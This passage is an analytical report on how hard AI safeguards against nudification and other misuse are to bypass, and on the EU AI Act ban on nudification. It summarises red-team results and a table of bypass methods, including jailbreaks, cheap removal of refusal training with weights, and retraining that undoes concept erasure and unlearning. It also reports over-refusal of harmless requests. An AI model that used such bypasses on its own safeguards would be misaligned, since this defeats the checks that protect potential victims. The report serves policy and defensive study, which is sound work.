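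OpenAI's models have still become harder to jailbreak from one generation to the next. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Part of that gain may come from the choice of prompts. For similar tests in its system card, OpenAI used prompts written to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly.

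The extra protection also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%.

More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. The money and effort a company put into its defences mattered far more. FAR.AI reached a similar conclusion, since every weakness it found was of a known type that other developers already defend against.

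A model can also resist jailbreaks better in one domain than in another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The institute found the same pattern and suggests that a category is easier to defend when it has few harmless uses. Nudification is close to many harmless uses, because people often edit clothes and bodies in photographs.

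### What expert hours mean for everyone else

An expert took seven hours to find a jailbreak, but using one that somebody has already found may take a few minutes. The institute's 10-minute result shows the difference, because that expert started from a weakness that was already public. Some jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests also included parts that a person could find in public forums and code repositories with about fifteen minutes of searching.

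If nobody has published a bypass, the figure understates how hard the block is for most people to get around. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Someone who impulsively asks an AI to undress a classmate is unlikely to spend an evening developing a bypass, let alone several weeks.

However, that person needs only one picture, which may not require a universal jailbreak. The institute found that protection can be uneven even within one category of misuse, and that systems answer some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A product that takes an expert many hours to break completely could therefore still produce the occasional forbidden picture for someone who simply asks.

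These hours may also not apply to images. Pictures are harder than text to disguise from an output classifier, which could make a block on images take longer to break. But companies have concentrated their strongest defences on biological and cyber misuse, so blocks on images may be weaker. A fair estimate for a photo editor would require experts to attack that editor.

### The kinds of block compared

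The table below compares bypasses by the access they needed, the effort they took and how much of the blocked capability they recovered. Where researchers tested several versions of a block, it lists the results that best indicate the block's strength.

| Block | Tested by | Access needed | Effort | What came back | Text or images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's restrictions on Grok | Reuters | Ordinary account | Asking the chatbot instead of the public account | Sexualised images from 29 of 43 requests | Images |
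| Output classifier from 2022 | Rando and colleagues | Prompts only | One ordinary prompt | About half of the explicit pictures, unaltered | Images |
| Layered filters with a probe | Cunningham and colleagues | Prompts only | 30 hours for one serious weakness | Useful answers to most of eight questions | Text |
| Refusal training | Arditi and colleagues | Weights | Under $5 of computing | Most refusals gone, general knowledge intact | Text |
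| Concept erasure with UCE | Chatthee and colleagues | Weights | 7 to 10 minutes of automated search | Nudity in 92% of cases | Images |
| Concept erasure with VisualErase | Its developers | Weights | Seven attacks, none of which retrained the model | Almost nothing | Images |
| Unlearning, three methods | Deeb and Roger | Fine-tuning | Training on 628 questions | At least 88% of the original model's accuracy | Text |
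| Leaving out texts on biological weapons | O'Brien and colleagues | Weights | 17 hours on two graphics processors, plus specialist papers | Limited; the models resisted throughout | Text |
| Leaving out pictures of children | Creţu and colleagues | Weights | 16 minutes on one graphics processor | Most of what the filter had blocked | Images |

The attacker's level of access affects the difficulty more than the kind of block does. An attacker who could only send prompts spent 30 hours attacking the best text filters, while someone with the weights could undo refusal training for a few dollars. The bypasses that need weights don't include any for filters, because a person running the model can leave the filters out.

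Leaving material out of training has the most mixed record. It held up well for a text model but badly when the material was pictures of children, perhaps because Creţu and colleagues' filter missed thousands of the pictures it was meant to remove. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of a protein model was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

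The table has no timed attack by experts on a well-defended hosted image editor, which would be the most useful row for judging nudification. OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 comes closest, but it used a fixed list of prompts.

### Whether friction is enough

The case for relying on friction starts with the fact that most of the people who used Grok's public account to undress strangers in images needed only a short, direct request. Suppose 100,000 people ask an image editor for such an image in a month, and each would get one if there were no block. If a block makes 97% of them give up and stops 90% of the attempts by the rest, 300 images remain. If someone then publishes a bypass and all 3,000 persistent users succeed with it, the total is still 97% lower than it would be without the block.

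A hosted service can also act against users who keep trying. OpenAI's systems send suspicious accounts for closer review, and the company may then make the model refuse more kinds of requests from those accounts, restrict their access or ban them. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that this works against biological misuse because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would create "meaningful friction". The argument is weaker for nudification, because a user who gets the picture on the third attempt may stop there, before the account looks suspicious.

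Fewer nudified photographs also mean fewer victims, so a block that reduces their number has a real benefit even if a determined expert could get around it.

That average doesn't help the people whom the block fails to protect. One picture can spread through a school in an afternoon, and the victim can't get the copies back. The added difficulty also does least to stop the people with the strongest motives, such as a former partner who has weeks to spend on one target. If those people cause more harm per picture than casual users do, a 97% fall in pictures reduces harm by less than 97%.

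Bypasses also tend to get easier. An expert finds one, somebody turns it into instructions or a website, and then people without the expert's skill can use it. A company that hosts its model can block the bypass, but only after learning about it, and people will already have made some pictures by then.

Companies that host models cannot control open-weight tools. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on leading systems still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. For cyberattacks, that period may be short, because the institute found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For nudification, the period has already passed. Anyone with a suitable computer has been able to run and modify a capable image model since 2022,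 so blocking a hosted editor can reduce how many people use the technology but can no longer delay it.

On balance, hosted services should be required to block these pictures even if the block only makes them harder to produce, because the number of victims depends heavily on how easy the pictures are to make. But the block is only partly enough. The company has to apply it at every entry point, look for bypasses and fix them quickly, and victims still need other remedies for the pictures that get through. A developer of open-weight models can't do most of this after release.

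### Where blocked users go

The benefit of a block also depends on whether the people it stops give up or go elsewhere. FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will usually try several, and concludes that the market's security depends on its weakest models. That is plausible for someone planning a serious attack, but FAR.AI offers no data on what blocked users do.

Grok provides some indirect evidence that added difficulty would reduce nudification. In early January 2026, by Genevieve Oh's count, Grok produced about 85 times as many sexualised images an hour as the average for the five other leading sites. Those sites already existed, so many of Grok's users evidently hadn't sought them out, or had used them much less. They made the images when a free tool appeared inside an app they already had open. This suggests that a good many would stop if the tool disappeared, although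 people who have made such images may look harder for a replacement than people who never have.

A proper test would compare visits to undressing sites before and after X restricted Grok, and allow for the publicity the scandal gave such tools. It would also have to count people who moved from Grok's public account to its chatbot, which was still producing the images.

Even a user who does move to another tool may cause less harm. Grok's public account often posted its edits as replies under the victim's own photograph, where the victim and everyone else could see them. Someone who makes a picture with a separate tool has to publish it themselves.

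### What the EU ban requires

The European Union now has its own legal standard for how much difficulty is enough. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, adds two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

One ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence.

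Article 5(1a) limits when a company breaks either ban by offering a system. The simpler case is a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, such as an app sold for undressing people. Under recital 12, one of the law's introductory explanatory notes, any tool for making intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

The other case covers general tools such as photo editors and chatbots. A company may not offer one if all of these conditions hold:

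1. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Getting that output doesn't require significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse when people observe or report it.

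Most image editors that can draw nudity and change clothes would meet the first condition. The word "reproducible" seems to exclude a result that nobody can repeat. Under the second condition, rewording a prompt clearly doesn't count as modifying the system and rebuilding it from scratch clearly would, but short retraining falls somewhere in between.

Most cases involving hosted tools depend on the third condition. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. The company must account for known misuse and foreseeable ways around its safeguards. The recital's examples include training data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. It doesn't mention concept erasure or unlearning, but the list is open-ended.

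Under Recital 12, the ban also shouldn't stop developers from building the technical capability to generate or alter images. A company can therefore comply with a model that is fully able to draw the forbidden picture, provided the safeguards make that picture hard enough to produce. The law leaves the choice of method to the company.

People and organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it with the aim of making the forbidden material, so a shop whose editor produces a nude image by accident does not. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a teenager who nudifies a classmate would usually fall outside this ban, though criminal law may still apply.

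Breaking an Article 5 ban carries the highest fines in the AI Act. Under Article 99, a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A company that runs an undressing app and has a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000.

### What the ban leaves out

The ban on intimate images applies only if the picture shows intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Recital 12 lists the parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban therefore doesn't cover editing an image to put a woman in an ordinary bikini without her consent, although such edits made up much of what the Grok account posted in January. It also doesn't cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or nude figures who aren't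 identifiable.

Virtual try-on tools and medical simulations remain lawful if they expose no intimate parts or the person has explicitly consented. Doctors may also use simulations that expose intimate parts to diagnose or treat a patient who can't consent, for example in an emergency. Article 5(1b) exempts edits that don't increase exposure or change the nature of a sexual act, such as brightening an existing nude photograph or replacing its background.

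The ban on child sexual abuse material has a narrower exception, for cases where national law recognises a right to handle it. This can cover police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. The exception for testing matters because a company can hardly show that its block works if testing it is a crime.

The new rules also cover entry points that earlier law missed. The EU's Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and app. The AI Act ban applies to AI systems wherever a company offers them. The EU has also given its AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission has similar powers over AI systems inside very large platforms. One regulator could therefore examine both the public Grok account and the chatbot.

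### Two invented cases

Suppose a company runs a photo editor on its own website. Its image model can draw nudity, but a prompt filter checks each request, an output classifier withholds explicit edits of uploaded photographs, and the company suspends accounts after repeated blocks. Forbidden output is foreseeable, and a user could get it without modifying anything, so whether the editor is legal depends on its safeguards.

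If outside testers find that the editor blocks about as much as its best competitors do, and the company fixes new bypasses within days, the company probably complies. One picture that gets through wouldn't change that, because recital 12 accepts a sufficient reduction in likelihood. The company would probably not comply if a slight change of wording defeated the filter, or if it protected its website but offered the same model through an unfiltered app. It could also fail to comply by ignoring reports from victims, even if its filters were excellent.

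In the other case, a developer publishes the weights of an image model after erasing its ability to generate nudity. The erasure resists every known prompt attack, but 20 minutes of retraining on one graphics processor restores the ability. Whether the erasure is enough depends largely on whether that retraining counts as a "significant technical modification".

One can reasonably argue that the retraining is significant, because the person has to collect pictures, set up the training and change the weights. On that reading, the developer hasn't broken the ban, but anyone who then publishes the retrained version as an undressing tool probably would, since that tool has the forbidden purpose. One can also argue that 20 minutes of retraining on ordinary equipment isn't significant, especially once somebody has shared a script that automates it.

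If the retraining doesn't count as significant, the developer has to show that its safeguards were reasonable and adequate for an open release, where it can't ban accounts or filter outputs on other people's computers. Recital 12 allows for this by tying corrective measures to how the developer distributes the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. But this applies to what the developer does after a bypass, and it is less clear how much weaker the original protection may be.

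The legal test also differs from the test for removal. If a model that never learned to draw nudity needed only slightly more than 20 minutes of training to acquire the ability, the blocked model's restoration ratio would be close to 1, and the ability would count as removed. A regulator who considered 20 minutes insignificant might still reach the same view of both models.

### Objections to the standard

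The law gives no number for "reliably", "reasonable" or "adequate". Even an editor that lets through only one forbidden attempt in 10,000 would produce 100 forbidden pictures a month if users made a million such attempts. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while recital 12 accepts ones that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, which seems easier to satisfy. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but can't use them to override its articles. Until regulators or judges decide some cases, a company can't know exactly how good its block has to be.

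This vagueness can be defended, because a fixed number would soon be out of date and companies could tune their products to pass one published test. A standard tied to the state of the art rises as defences improve. It also makes comparisons such as FAR.AI's useful to regulators, because a company whose model breaks for $58 would struggle to call its safeguards state of the art when its competitors' hold at $14,000. However, no such comparison yet exists for image editors, and if the whole industry's safeguards were poor, a company could meet the standard with poor safeguards of its own.

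Another objection is that companies will block too much. The European Union acknowledges that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but defends them as closely tailored because they exempt unrealistic art and images of consenting adults. However, a company can't tell from a photograph who consented, and it faces a fine of 7% of turnover. The cheapest way to comply is to refuse all nudity in edited photographs, including the lawful kinds the exceptions are meant to protect.

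People who want the capability gone will think the law requires too little, because a company may keep a model that can make nude images of anyone as long as the filters work. A stricter law would have to forbid models that can draw a realistic nude body, which would end much lawful art and medical illustration. It would also require developers to remove the capability from models already in use, which they can't yet do reliably.

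The bans may be hardest to enforce against the services that do the most deliberate harm. A regulator can fine a large company, which also has a legal department and a reputation to protect, but an undressing app may have an anonymous owner outside the EU and use an open-weight model that can be copied for free, so it can close under one name and reopen under another.
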